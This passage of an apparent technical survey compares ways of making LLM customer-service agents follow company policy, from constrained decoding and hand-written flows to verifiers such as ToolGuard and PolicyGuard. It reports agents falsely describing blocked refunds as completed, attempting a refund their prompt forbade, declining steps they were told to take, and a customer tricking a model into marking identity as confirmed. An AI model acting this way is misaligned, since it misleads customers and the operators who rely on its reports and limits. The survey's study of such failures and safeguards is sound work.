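Constrained decoding can also make a model follow a flow. In *FLAP*, Roy, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) had models plan how to handle requests in travel, banking, insurance and restaurant booking. Their software recorded which steps had to come before others and which tool calls needed another call's output. For example, a flight search needs airport codes, so the agent has to look those up first.

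A single token rarely shows whether the next step is in order. The algorithm therefore looks ahead, completing the current thought and tool call for each of several candidate tokens. It gives each result a score, H, for how well it fits the permitted steps, the permitted calls, the customer's request and the required format. It then combines H with the model's own probability for the token, P:

S = (1 − λ)P + λH

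With λ = 0.5, a token that leads to an out-of-order call might have P = 0.6 and H = 0.1, for a score of 0.35. A token with P = 0.3 and H = 0.8 would rank above it, with a score of 0.55.

On 260 requests, the average share of out-of-order calls in plans by Mistral-7B, a small model, fell from 40.3% to between 3.6% and 7.7%, depending on the version of the method. The tested versions lowered the scores of forbidden calls without excluding them, so some still got through. The share of out-of-order flow steps rose from 3.1% to between 5.1% and 6.5%. Roy and colleagues also planned everything in advance, assuming customers wouldn't change their minds, and didn't check values such as amounts. The method is slow and needs the model's token probabilities, which are hard to get from commercial providers.

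A later system, Agent-C, enforces such rules strictly during the conversation (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*). Developers write each rule in a formal language. For example, one rule for τ-bench's shop lets the agent open an order only if it has already successfully looked up the customer by email and the order belongs to that customer. As the model writes a tool call, a solver (a program that determines whether logical conditions can all hold) checks whether the call would break a rule. If it would, the software makes the model go back and try something else.

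The results on τ-bench's shop and airline tasks for two leading models of the time were:

| Model | Followed the tool rules, without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Completed the task within the rules, without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

In one test, a customer insisted on a refund to PayPal for an order paid by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund although its prompt forbade it. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to an employee.

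The perfect score follows from the design, because the software checks every call against the formal rules before the call runs. The score doesn't cover rules that nobody has formalised, or false promises to customers. Kamath and colleagues found that leading models can translate written policies into the formal language, but the software would enforce a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one. With closed commercial models, Agent-C can't control individual tokens, so it has the model redo larger pieces of the call. This makes it more like a verifier, which checks what the agent proposes to do.

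### Re-ranking the candidates

Many company guidelines describe the usual order of work but allow some departures from it. A softer limit can make unusual steps less likely without forbidding them. In *Guideline Compliance in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built such a limit into a system called GuidedTOD. A small language model proposes several next actions, and the system re-ranks them using a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each action based only on the one before it.

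The company's guidelines supply the initial links between actions, and training conversations supply the probabilities. If employees looked up an order 1,000 times and checked the customer's identity next in 950 cases, that transition gets 0.95. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

α log P_model(a) + (1 − α) log P_chain(a)

where α = 0.9 puts most of the weight on the model.

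On the ABCD conversations, adding the chain raised the share of dialogues with every action and value predicted correctly from 34.4% to 61.9%. On a measure that gives credit for shorter correct sequences, GuidedTOD scored about 20 percentage points higher than earlier systems. Combining the chain and the model corrected mistakes that each made alone. The model alone predicted 71.1% of individual actions correctly, the chain alone 76.8%, and the two together 84.8%.

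However, the re-ranking is too weak to enforce an identity check. Suppose employees skipped the check in 50 of the 1,000 cases and went straight to the refund. The chain rates the check 19 times as likely as an immediate refund, but if the model scores the refund at 0.6 and the check at 0.3, the refund still ranks higher. With α = 0.9, the chain can reverse that two-to-one preference only if it rates the check more than 2^9, or 512, times as likely. As written, the formula excludes any transition that never occurs in the training data, but that could also block a rare, legitimate exception.

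Higher accuracy here also means closer agreement with what employees did, which isn't always what the guidelines prescribe. In five of the ten types of request, none of the test conversations exactly followed a written sequence, and the best match was about 25%. Some of the differences may be harmless extra steps. Wen and colleagues show one error that would have cost money. A customer complained about a double charge of $20, and GuidedTOD chose to refund it when it should have queried the company's system, which showed the charge was not a mistake. The chain used only the previous action, so it couldn't take into account whether the customer was owed anything.

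### Searching a hand-built dialogue graph

Väth and Vu (2025), in *Towards Zero-Shot, Controllable Dialog Planning with LLMs*, restrict what the agent can say by using a graph of replies and questions that experts have written in advance. The links in the graph represent the user's possible answers. A language model helps find a path through the graph, but the user sees only the experts' text, with details such as a country filled in.

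If the user's request is vague, the agent goes through the graph one question at a time. For a specific question, a search picks the 15 most similar entries, and the language model removes those that don't help answer it. The software then finds the paths to the remaining entries, silently follows the part they share, and asks a question only where they divide. For "Can I book first class?", it might skip the general questions about the trip and ask whether the user is travelling by train or plane.

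The previous version learned its route by reinforcement learning and needed up to seven days of training for a graph of 123 entries, even if only one entry had changed. The new version needs no retraining. With GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded in 84% to 99% of simulated conversations on three subjects, compared with 74% to 76% for the previous version.

In tests with people asking about travel expenses, the success rates were 86.76% and 77.05%. The new agent took longer, averaging 10.2 turns against 7.4. Väth and Vu report the difference in success rates as statistically significant, but the percentages match 59 of 68 conversations and 47 of 61, and a standard two-sided test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.15, so the simulations are the stronger evidence.

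A model restricted to approved text can still select accurate text that doesn't apply to the user. During development, a user asked about the allowance for a nine-hour trip, and the model selected the rule for trips of less than eight hours. Adding worked examples to the prompt and making the model justify its choices reduced such errors, but the filtering step still found only 84% of the relevant entries in the development tests.

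*PolicyGuide*, by Kang and colleagues, uses a graph to direct a customer-service agent that writes its own replies. At each turn, a second model goes through the company's workflow, stops at the first unmet requirement and tells the agent how to meet it. The second model authorises a state-changing call only when all prerequisites are complete. Code stores the current position in the workflow, but a model decides whether each requirement has been met. The restriction therefore depends on that model's judgement, whereas in a hand-written flow code alone picks the next step.

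### When enforcement helps

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared different ways of using the same rules. Their agents worked through projects such as buying equipment, in which some steps depended on others and the agent could repeat a finished step only on explicit instructions. The agents received either the conversation alone, an accurate checklist, or an instruction at each turn such as "already done". In the strictest version, they received the instruction and code also refused any step that was cancelled, blocked or already complete. The table gives the share of ten-step projects finished without a single error:

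| Information or control | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| Accurate checklist | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| Instruction at each turn | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| Instruction and enforcement | 98% | 98% | 95% |

Enforcement helped most when the model reasoned least. With reasoning, the gap between the last two rows was too small to rule out chance.

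The gate (the code that refuses steps) depended on an accurate record of the project. When the researchers added random errors to that record, about 0.8 per project, success fell from 98% to 72%. With about 1.9 errors per project, it fell to 41%. Rewording the users' requests also lowered the success rate with enforcement, from 100% to 78%. The software still matched nearly 98% of the reworded requests to the right step, but one mistake was enough to make a project fail.

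The gate also couldn't make an agent act. In one set of tests, agents left out 68 steps they should have taken. In 35 of these cases, the software had wrongly marked the step as blocked. In another 17, the agent declined a step even though the software had directed it to proceed.

On τ²-bench's airline tasks, a gate based on the airline's policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%, but just showing the model the same information gave 52%. The gate blocked every change that broke its rules, but the agent still made wrongful changes in 35% of conversations, down from 54%, because a change can satisfy all the rules and still be wrong for the customer. The smaller Qwen model rarely attempted changes that broke the rules, and the gate made no difference to its results.

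Enforcement can do harm when a rule depends on the meaning of free text. On another test, PM-Bench, agents had to recognise from a description when a planned action was due. The smaller model succeeded 63% of the time with the conversation alone, but only 55% when a gate enforced a model's judgement of what was due. The gate refused about 22 actions per run, of which 17 were due. An airline's rule that agents may offer compensation only after a customer complains would pose the same problem. Code can check whether the flight was late, but a model has to judge whether "well, that was a fun six hours" is a complaint.

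Blocking an action also doesn't stop the agent from saying that the action was taken. In the project tests, the smaller model's replies described 70 of 86 refused steps as completed. A shop's customer could read that a refund is on its way when the software has blocked it. Zhang and colleagues then had the software report each refusal to the agent before the agent finished its reply, and none of the next 89 refusals led to a false report.

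## Hand-written flows with a language model interpreting the user

With an action mask, a model chooses the next step and code rules out forbidden choices. Developers can instead have code choose every step, as in the old state machines, and use a language model only to work out what the customer wants. Rasa's CALM, which Bocklisch and colleagues designed to replace the intent classifier, works this way.

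### Commands, flows and the stack

A flow in CALM lists what the agent must collect from the customer, what it must look up and how the steps branch. It contains no sample messages and no map of how the conversation might go. The shop's refund flow, with the newer 14-day window, could look like this in simplified form:

```
refund: pay back an order that the customer wants to return
  1. collect order_number
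  2. collect email
  3. look up the order
       email does not match     -> hand over
       arrived over 14 days ago -> refuse
       amount over $50          -> hand over
  4. collect confirmation (always ask)
       no                       -> end
  5. issue the refund
```

Each time the customer writes, the model receives the conversation so far, descriptions of the flows, and the slots that the current flow needs. It usually outputs one to three commands. There are seven kinds: start a flow, cancel one, set a slot, ask which of several flows the customer means, hand over to an employee, answer from the company's documents, and make small talk. Ordinary code checks the commands, then runs the flow until the flow needs another message from the customer. The flow's replies come from templates.

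The code keeps unfinished flows in a stack and always runs the newest one. If a customer interrupts a refund with a question, the agent answers it and returns to the refund. Ready-made flows, known as repair patterns, handle corrections, interruptions and cancellations, so the developer only has to write the flow for a conversation that goes as planned.

Suppose a customer wants a refund for order 5521 but first types 5512, the number of another of their orders:

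| What the customer does | Commands from the model | What the code does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a refund on order 5512 | StartFlow(refund), SetSlot(order_number, 5512) | Skips step 1 because the slot is full, and requests the email address | refund |
| Gives the address | SetSlot(email, the address) | Finds a $40 order that arrived 12 days ago and requests confirmation | refund |
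| Corrects the number to 5521 | SetSlot(order_number, 5521) | Puts the correction pattern on top of the refund, finds a $35 order that arrived 9 days ago, and requests confirmation again | refund |
| Asks how long the money will take | KnowledgeAnswer | Puts a document search on top of the refund, answers, and requests confirmation again | refund |
| Agrees | SetSlot(confirmation, true) | Refunds $35 | empty |

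The correction needs the most care because, if the code changed the order number without repeating step 3, it would pay for order 5521 based on order 5512's delivery date. Developers can replace the default patterns, so the shop can make the flow return to the lookup. It should test this with an order that is too old.

The model also interprets replies in context, which intent classifiers do badly. In one of Bocklisch and colleagues' examples, the agent asks whether a customer is travelling in economy class, the customer answers "sadly", and the model sets the corresponding slot to true. When a bank customer writes only "card", the model outputs a command that leads the agent to ask whether they want to freeze, unfreeze or cancel a card.

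### What the code guarantees

CALM guarantees the order of the steps and the branching. The shop's agent can't issue a refund through this flow until it has completed steps 1 to 4, and at each branch it follows the values on record, however the customer words the request. The model has no command for skipping a step or rewriting a flow. Bocklisch and colleagues conclude that a customer can't override the business logic by hiding instructions to the model in a message (prompt injection).

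But the code can't guarantee that the model started the right flow or recorded the right value:

| Possible error | Does the flow prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The agent pays before checking the email address | Yes |
| The agent refunds $80 | Yes, if the amount comes from the order record |
| The model starts a refund for a customer who wants an exchange | No, but the customer may notice at step 4 |
| The model records the number of another of the customer's orders | No, but the customer may notice at step 4 |
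| The model records a "no" as a "yes" | No |
| An answer from the company's documents gives the wrong refund period | No |

The guarantee also depends on where each value comes from. If the model could fill a slot named *identity_confirmed*, a customer might write "you've already checked who I am", and the model might set it to true. The code would then correctly follow the branch for a confirmed identity, even though no one had confirmed it. In the money-transfer flow that Bocklisch and colleagues use as an example, a lookup determines whether the customer has enough money, so the customer can't set that value by claiming to have enough. The slot for final confirmation can be filled only after the agent has asked for it.

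Two optional features give the model more influence. One uses a language model to reword the templates to fit the conversation better, which risks changing their meaning. A shop that wants customers to read "14 days" should switch off rewording for that reply. The other feature is for companies with too many flows to describe in one prompt. It finds the flows most similar to the customer's message and shows the model only those. Bocklisch and colleagues report that the right flow was always among the top 20. But their example assistant had only 14 flows, so if the figure comes from that assistant, the top 20 would always have included every flow.

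### The comparison with intent-based chatbots

Bocklisch and colleagues built the same banking assistant twice, once with CALM and GPT-4 and once with an intent classifier, and tested both on 71 scripted conversations. The CALM version passed 95.8% of them and the intent-based version 47.9%. The intent-based version passed 22 of the 24 conversations in the largest category but only 12 of the other 47. The CALM version passed 44 of those 47, largely because its repair patterns handled detours that the developers would otherwise have had to program. It also needed fewer lines of code and data, 1,169 against 1,713.

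The test favours CALM in some ways. Rasa's own staff built both versions using the 71 conversations as a guide, so neither version was tested on new conversations. More work on the older design would presumably have raised its score. Each conversation also had only one wording, although handling varied wording is a large part of the model's job. Bocklisch and colleagues warn against relying too much on the numbers.

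Since that test in early 2024, the usual alternative to CALM has become an agent with all its rules in the prompt, which Bocklisch and colleagues didn't test. The closest evidence is the JourneyBench experiment, where GPT-4o did better when a program tracked the procedure. Newer models should choose commands more accurately than GPT-4, but they also follow prompts better, so the size of CALM's advantage today is unclear.

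### Advice before a decision and a check after it

When no flow matches a request, CALM searches documents, makes small talk or passes the user to an employee. Some developers let the model choose the steps as well, within limits set by a written procedure. *FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a system from the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University, describes each procedure in a mixture of plain language and code. The procedure lists the actions and the steps that must come before each one. For example, the agent can't look for hospital appointments until it has checked that the department exists.

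Before the model proposes a reply or a tool call, one set of programs determines which actions are unavailable and passes this information to the model. A second set checks the proposal and can reject it. After a rejection, the model receives feedback and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

The conditions apply to some replies as well as to tool calls. If a customer writes "Just tell me the result of the appointment", the agent can't announce a booking until it has called the booking software. This addresses the false reports that Zhang and colleagues observed when code blocked an action. However, FlowAgent's general reply for questions outside the procedure has no conditions, so a model could still make a false announcement there.

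FlowAgent's guarantee is also narrower than CALM's. The listed conditions establish that a step has taken place, but the instructions for handling its result are in the text that the model reads. If the shop listed the identity check as a condition for a refund, the agent could meet that condition by running the check, even if the customer failed it. The refund software would also have to confirm that the customer passed.

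Shi, Cai and colleagues tested the system on simulated customers, some of whom changed their minds, skipped steps or avoided the agent's questions. The table shows how often GPT-4o achieved the customer's main goals with FlowAgent, and with the best of three ways of putting the procedure in a prompt. STAR and SGD are public collections of task-oriented conversations:

| Test set | Prompt, ordinary customers | FlowAgent, ordinary customers | Prompt, unexpected behaviour | FlowAgent, unexpected behaviour |
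|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent's own | 62.5% | 67.7% | 18.2% | 32.0% |
| STAR | 40.2% | 42.8% | 5.2% | 10.2% |
| SGD | 34.6% | 32.8% | 4.0% | 7.2% |

With ordinary customers, FlowAgent did slightly better on two sets and slightly worse on the third. When customers behaved unexpectedly, it nearly doubled the success rate but still failed most of the time. On Tencent's own set, its success rate fell by more than half under these conditions, though Shi, Cai and colleagues describe its decline as slight. A judge model scored whether customers got what they wanted, so these figures don't measure adherence directly.

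The advice before each decision often raised success more than the check after it. In a separate experiment on Tencent's set, removing the check lowered success from 57.3% to 55.7%, and removing the advice as well lowered it to 43.8%. STAR showed the same pattern. On SGD the check mattered more, and removing it lowered success from 16.7% to 8.3%. A company would still want to keep the check, because advice can't stop a model from making a forbidden call.

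### A prompt and tools for each state

*A Practical Approach for Building Production-Grade Conversational Agents with Workflow Graphs* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping agent from the Korean internet company Kakao that has recommended gifts to the public since December 2024. Kakao gives the model a different prompt at each point in the conversation. Among other rules, the agent must not offer alcohol or cigarettes to minors and must present a brand's story before explaining why it recommends a product.

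Each state in Kakao's graph has its own instructions and tools, and can hide parts of the conversation from the model. In the state for writing the purchase message, the model receives only the details of the purchase, so it can't confuse them with those of a product the customer considered earlier. Conversations start in a general chat state, where the model either answers the customer itself or makes a tool call that leads to a more specific state. The model therefore gets the right instructions for a purchase only if it chooses a tool call that leads to the purchase state.

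Fine-tuning such an agent raises a problem, because one conversation contains replies written under several sets of instructions. Ordinary training would teach a state to imitate them all. Kakao's engineers instead train each state only on its own replies:

L(θ) = − Σ_i m_i log p_θ(o_i | s, x_1, o_1, …, x_i)

Here s is the state's prompt, x_i is the i-th message from the customer or a tool, o_i is the agent's reply, and m_i is 1 if this state produced the reply and 0 otherwise. The model still reads the other replies as context. For the shop, m_i would prevent the state that answers general questions from learning to announce refunds.

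The training conversations came from annotators who talked to a GPT-4o prototype and corrected its mistakes. On 161 test conversations, the results were:

| Model | Right tool call: one long prompt | Graph | Graph and training | Right format: one long prompt | Graph | Graph and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 57.8% | 61.6% | 88.4% | 73.4% | 81.3% | 96.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.2% | 71.1% | 88.7% | 69.2% | 88.2% | 96.6% |
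| Kakao's model | 74.4% | 79.0% | 89.0% | 65.5% | 95.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 88.8% | not tested | 77.8% | 96.4% | not tested |

For most of the models, the graph improved formatting more than training did, probably because each prompt was shorter. Training improved tool calls more than the graph did. Park and colleagues didn't train a model without the graph, so a trained model with one long prompt might have chosen tools equally well. The test conversations also came from the same collection as the training data, which favours the trained models over GPT-4o. In live comparisons, testers mostly rated the trained model at least as highly as GPT-4o, except in ordinary chat, where GPT-4o was more fluent.

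Graphs like Kakao's can become crowded. If a customer may ask for an employee in any of 20 states, a plain graph needs 20 arrows. Statecharts reduce the number by letting a state contain other states. An arrow from the outer state "refund" then applies to every step inside it, so the developer draws it once. Developers have combined statecharts with language models by attaching a piece of prompt to each state and transition. The shop could attach "never promise a refund before the checks are complete" to the outer state and "ask for the order number" to an inner one, and the model would receive both. The rule against promises would still be only an instruction, with the same weaknesses as any other written rule.

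### Decision tables

Many branches in a refund flow depend on a few facts and have little to do with the conversation. A company can move them into a decision table, in which each row gives a combination of conditions and an outcome. The usual standard is Decision Model and Notation (DMN). For American orders, the shop's table could be:

| Clearance item | Days since delivery | Amount | Outcome |
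|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any | Any | Refuse |
| No | Over 14 | Any | Refuse |
| No | 14 or fewer | Over $50 | Hand over |
| No | 14 or fewer | $50 or less | Refund |

Software can check that every possible order matches exactly one row. For example, a new row that gives loyalty members 60 days on everything will overlap with the row for clearance items, and the check will show the shop this conflict before a customer runs into it.

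There are two ways to use such a table with a language model. In *DMN-Guided Prompting* (2025), the table guides the prompt and the model applies the logic, so it can still misread a row. Alternatively, software can evaluate the table and return the outcome, which is correct whenever the inputs are. If the model decides when to call this software, it may fail to do so or may supply the wrong inputs. The shop can prevent both errors by having the flow call the software with facts from the order record.

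In a June 2026 talk summarised in QCon AI Boston's *Decision Models in Agentic Architectures*, Alex Porcelli argues that ordinary code tends to obscure the connection between a company rule and its implementation, while a table keeps it visible. He wants business managers to own the tables and engineers to maintain the surrounding system. Porcelli heads a company that sells decision models, but the advantage for updates is plausible, since a manager who knows the returns policy can check four rows of a table more easily than a page of code.

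### Salesforce and Agent Script

The best-known commercial move towards fixed steps came from Salesforce, which sells customer-management software and Agentforce, a platform companies use to build agents. In December 2025, The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* summarises the reasons given by Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice-president. She said that models are partly random and tend to ignore some instructions, and that agents drifted, losing track of their task when users asked distracting questions.

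Salesforce denied that it was retreating. As Morgan reports in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, Madhav Thattai, the chief operating officer of its AI business, replied that "we've said this from the start – the LLM alone is not sufficient". But he confirmed that Salesforce had seen models drop instructions and drift in complicated workflows, and he considered 90% consistency unacceptable in finance or healthcare.

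The dates support part of this reply. Salesforce had announced Agent Script, its language for combining fixed logic with model reasoning, two months before the report. A post on the company's developer blog that October described a pilot and promised a public test version for November (Winkelmeyer, 2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) described the language as central to the new platform. But Salesforce's technical guide describes the previous Agentforce as a loop in which the model made every decision and nothing could enforce a sequence of steps. Executives may always have believed that models needed more support, but the earlier product didn't provide it in this form.

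Salesforce also has a commercial interest in the argument. It sells the scripting tools, and customers whose scripts run only on its platform will find it harder to leave. Its public case for scripts consists mostly of examples, such as an internal quiz agent that focused too much on minor technical details, and includes no comparison of error rates with and without scripts. Its admission that models drop instructions is more persuasive, because it reflects badly on a product Salesforce had been selling.

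### How Agent Script divides the work

An Agent Script combines logic that runs as code with prompts that the model interprets. The author can make an action available only under a stated condition. In Salesforce's bank-transfer example, the transfer action stays off the model's list of available actions until code has checked the accounts, the amount and the limit. This is an action mask inside a larger script. Salesforce advises developers never to let the model set the variable that controls the condition, for the same reason that CALM's model should not fill *identity_confirmed*.

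The guide also describes two pitfalls that could interact badly. If an action's condition remains true after the action has run, the model may call the action repeatedly. A developer could prevent this by changing the variable that the condition depends on, in a block of code that runs after the model finishes. But the platform skips that block if the model displays an action's result directly to the customer. A developer who doesn't know this could leave a shop's refund action available after the first refund, and the agent could pay twice. Salesforce recommends making the condition false as part of the action itself.

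The new version of Agentforce became generally available in February 2026. Salesforce's *TDX 2026 Roundup* (2026) describes how the company published the language's specification and compiler as open-source software in April while keeping control of the specification. heise online's *AI rules instead of black box* reports that Salesforce also began extending fixed orchestration to other vendors' agents, with a test version in April and general release planned for June. The extension remains closely tied to Salesforce's infrastructure.

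The company has since given its agents more autonomy too. *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats* (Rijo, 2026) describes seven ready-made agents, announced in September, whose behaviour customers can specify in Agent Script. One of them, a sales agent called Hunter, can pursue a goal for weeks, making and revising its own plan. It was in a pilot, with general release planned for November. Salesforce didn't explain in the announcement how companies would set the limits on when Hunter may act without a salesperson's approval. In 2026, Salesforce therefore seems to be dividing the work between scripts and language models rather than moving away from language models.

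### The cost of writing flows and keeping to them

With flows, developers must again write much of what language models had seemed to make unnecessary. CALM saves them from writing the handling of corrections and digressions, but someone still has to write a flow for each task. Its banking assistant needed 1,169 lines for 14 flows, or about 84 lines per flow. At that rate, a company with 200 flows would have nearly 17,000 lines to maintain, and a change to the refund window might affect several flows.

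Salesforce expects AI coding agents to write most Agent Scripts. Writing the scripts should then take less time, but somebody still has to find out what the company's rules are. The AI developers in τ^τ-Bench did this poorly, so a company that uses AI to write its flows needs someone who knows the rules to review the flows.

Rigid rules can also make an agent less useful. Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* recounts how the company's own support agent began recommending competitors' software to customers. The team added a rule against ever mentioning another company's product, and the agent could no longer help people connect Salesforce to tools they already owned. The team then replaced the rule with an instruction to act in the customer's best interest while remembering that it works for Salesforce. That restored the useful answers but meant trusting the model's judgement again,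 a tradeoff that is probably worth making for software advice but would not be for the $50 refund limit.

*ADL* (Zeng and Yan, 2025), a paper on a language for building chatbots, argues that programmers can't foresee every interaction and that bots with rigid flows "fall apart" when users have more freedom. CALM's repair patterns partly address this objection by letting a customer correct a number or ask a question without breaking the flow. They don't help a customer who wants to return half an order and exchange the rest if the shop never wrote a flow for that.

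Zeng and Yan let flows and model-driven agents call each other. When something unexpected happens, the flow stops and passes control to an agent that follows plain-language instructions. This handles unusual requests better, but it can undo the flow's guarantee. If the agent can also call the refund tool, a customer can leave the flow by making an unusual request and get a refund without the checks. The shop should therefore make the refund tool available only inside the flow, and let the agent explain, search and hand over the conversation.

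## Checking an agent's actions against company rules

A company can also let the model run the whole conversation and check only the changes it tries to make. The model asks questions, looks up orders and writes its own replies. When it proposes a state-changing call, such as a refund, the software holds the call until a verifier, which may be a program or a second model, checks it against company policy. If the verifier approves, the call runs; otherwise, the model receives a refusal, usually with a reason, and continues the conversation.

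A verifier checks a finished call, including the order number and the amount, whereas an action mask removes forbidden options before the model chooses. A verifier therefore works with rented models whose token probabilities the company can't control. It also tests each call against the rules, while Meituan's live inspection looks for known types of error. Besides allowing or blocking a call, a verifier can hold it for a person's approval. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that does this for sensitive calls, which would suit the shop's refunds over $50.

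### Three verifiers and a refund on day 20

Suppose a customer wants to return a $40 order that arrived 20 days ago, but the limit for returns is 14 days. The customer has passed the identity check and agreed to the refund, and the model wrongly calls the refund tool.

The shop could have compiled its rules into code in advance. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) presents ToolGuard, a system developed at IBM that does this with a language model. The model reads the policy, assigns each rule to the tools it governs, and writes example requests that comply with the rule or break it. It turns these examples into tests, then writes a guard function for each tool and revises it until it passes the tests or reaches its limit on attempts. The shop's guard would look up the order, calculate that 20 is more than 14, and refuse.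 No model takes part in that decision, so the same facts always produce the same result. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* documents a ready-made component that generates ToolGuard code for agent developers and stores it for reuse.

Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, write the rules as logical statements instead. When the agent proposes a call, a language model extracts the relevant facts from the conversation and the call. The software adds the statement that the refund is allowed and asks a solver called Z3 whether everything can be true at once:

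```
refund_allowed → days_since_delivery ≤ 14
days_since_delivery = 20
refund_allowed
```

These three lines contradict each other, so the software blocks the refund and gives the agent the conflicting statements as an explanation. The solver's logic is exact, but its result depends on what the model extracted. If the model misreads the delivery date as 12 days ago, the solver approves the refund.

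The third kind of verifier is a second language model that reads the whole conversation. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) gives this model the company policy and a checklist for each state-changing tool. For the day-20 refund, the model would mark the identity check and the customer's consent as met and the 14-day limit as not met. It would then block the call and tell the agent in a sentence or two what is wrong and what to do next. It is instructed to rely only on facts from tool results, but because it is a language model, it may reach a different verdict on an identical case.

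All three can handle this refund because the deciding fact is a date in the order record. Consent is harder to check in code, which needs a recorded confirmation or a list of phrases to recognise a reply such as "go on then". *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that a compiled monitor raised compliance on customer-service tasks from 48% to 93%. But according to Kang and colleagues, the paper's published airline policy detects conditions such as consent by searching for keywords, which fails when customers phrase things differently.

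### Errors in turning prose into rules

A language model usually writes the first translation of company policy into code or logic, and its mistakes can make a rule too loose or too strict.

Winston and colleagues found a loose one in a translation by Amazon's automated reasoning tool. The tool produced about 600 lines and covered around 95% of the policy, according to a judge model. One rule stated that customers could cancel a booking within 24 hours, but nothing stated that they couldn't cancel later. The equivalent mistake for the shop is to reverse the arrow:

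```
days_since_delivery ≤ 14 → refund_allowed
```

A rule that allows refunds "within 14 days" doesn't forbid one on day 20, so the solver finds no contradiction and the refund goes through, even though people would read the rule as "only within 14 days". Winston and colleagues had to find and tighten such rules by hand, partly by running the agent and looking at what got past the check.

Missing facts can also make a check too lenient. If a solver tests only whether a refund could be consistent with the rules and has no delivery date, it will fill in one that allows the refund. Winston and colleagues' system therefore needs its list of the facts that the model must supply for each tool.

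Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, counted the opposite kind of mistake, rules that are too strict. Their language model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer. The rule also blocked the two lookup tools that identify customers, so no conversation could start. Another rule required the customer's confirmation for eight tools that only read data, such as the one that checks a flight's status.

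NOMOS catches many of these faults with simple checks that need no model or solver. For example, it checks whether a rule blocks the only tool that could satisfy it, and whether the tool has the argument the rule reads. Such checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. A larger model made some of the same mistakes. Of 91 candidate rules it wrote, six read an argument their tool did not have.

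A rule can pass all these checks and still be wrong, so NOMOS replays the rules over recorded conversations in which an unguarded agent completed its task. During development, this exposed a rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls to one tool in successful conversations. The shop could do the same with past refunds that an employee has confirmed were correct, leaving out any that only the old 30-day limit allowed.

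ToolGuard's translation was also imperfect. Zwerdling and colleagues wrote 61 tests by hand for the airline's state-changing tools. The best guard code passed 82% of them on average when people had listed the rules for each tool, and 75% when a model had. The best model at listing rules found 77% of the relevant passages, and it did worse when the researchers added irrelevant rules to the document. Missing rules are a bigger problem than irrelevant ones, because a reviewer can delete an irrelevant rule more easily than notice a missing one.

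Some newer systems add mathematical proofs. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof-checking language Lean to prove that its verifier applies its formal rules exactly. The verifier also refuses any call for which a required fact is missing. *interwhen* (2026) describes a model that writes a check, such as whether a refund goes to the permitted payment method, and a proof that the check matches a formal specification. Neither proof shows that the formal rules match what the company intended.

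PolicyGuard reduces this risk by keeping the original policy in the verifier's prompt. Of the 43 rules in the airline policy, the generated checklist included 34 in full and eight in part, and omitted one. It also gave some passengers three free bags instead of four. A verifier that had only the checklist, and was told to block a call if any item was unmet, lowered the agent's success rate from 44% to 29% on tasks that required an action.

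### Blocking too much

A verifier also has to let permitted calls through. Of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, 24 require the agent to refuse a change and 26 require it to make one. Kang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on each task four times with ToolGuard and four times without it. With ToolGuard, pass^1 (the average success rate) rose from 0.865 to 0.969 on the tasks that required a refusal, but fell from 0.433 to 0.212 on those that required a change. Across all runs, this amounted to 10 more correct refusals and 23 fewer correct changes.

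ToolGuard would do more damage at a company whose customers mostly ask for things they are entitled to. If only one request in ten required a refusal and these success rates stayed the same, ToolGuard would lower overall success from about 48% to 29%.

In an earlier test by its developers, ToolGuard raised pass^1 from 0.450 to 0.685 and pass^10 from 0.227 to 0.500. But the test used only the 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so it could hardly detect over-blocking.

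The later comparison has its own weakness, since it comes from the team behind two rival systems. ToolGuard's design lets its guards read the conversation, but in this team's tests they received no chat history. Without it, a guard can't tell whether a customer has agreed to a change, so it must either ignore the consent rule or block calls that comply with it.

This table gives pass^4 for three agents on the same airline tasks. In each case, PolicyGuard's verifier was the same model as the agent:

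| Agent | Must refuse: no verifier | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard | Must act: no verifier | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.750 | 0.875 | 1.000 | 0.192 | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.192 | 0.577 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.750 | 0.792 | 1.000 | 0.231 | 0.115 | 0.231 |

ToolGuard halved GPT-5.4's pass^1 on the action tasks but left its pass^4 unchanged. The agent completed the same number of tasks in all four attempts as before, but it stopped completing many of the tasks it had previously completed only some of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost the most because it had been doing well without help. PolicyGuard made all three agents refuse reliably without making any of them less reliable on the action tasks.

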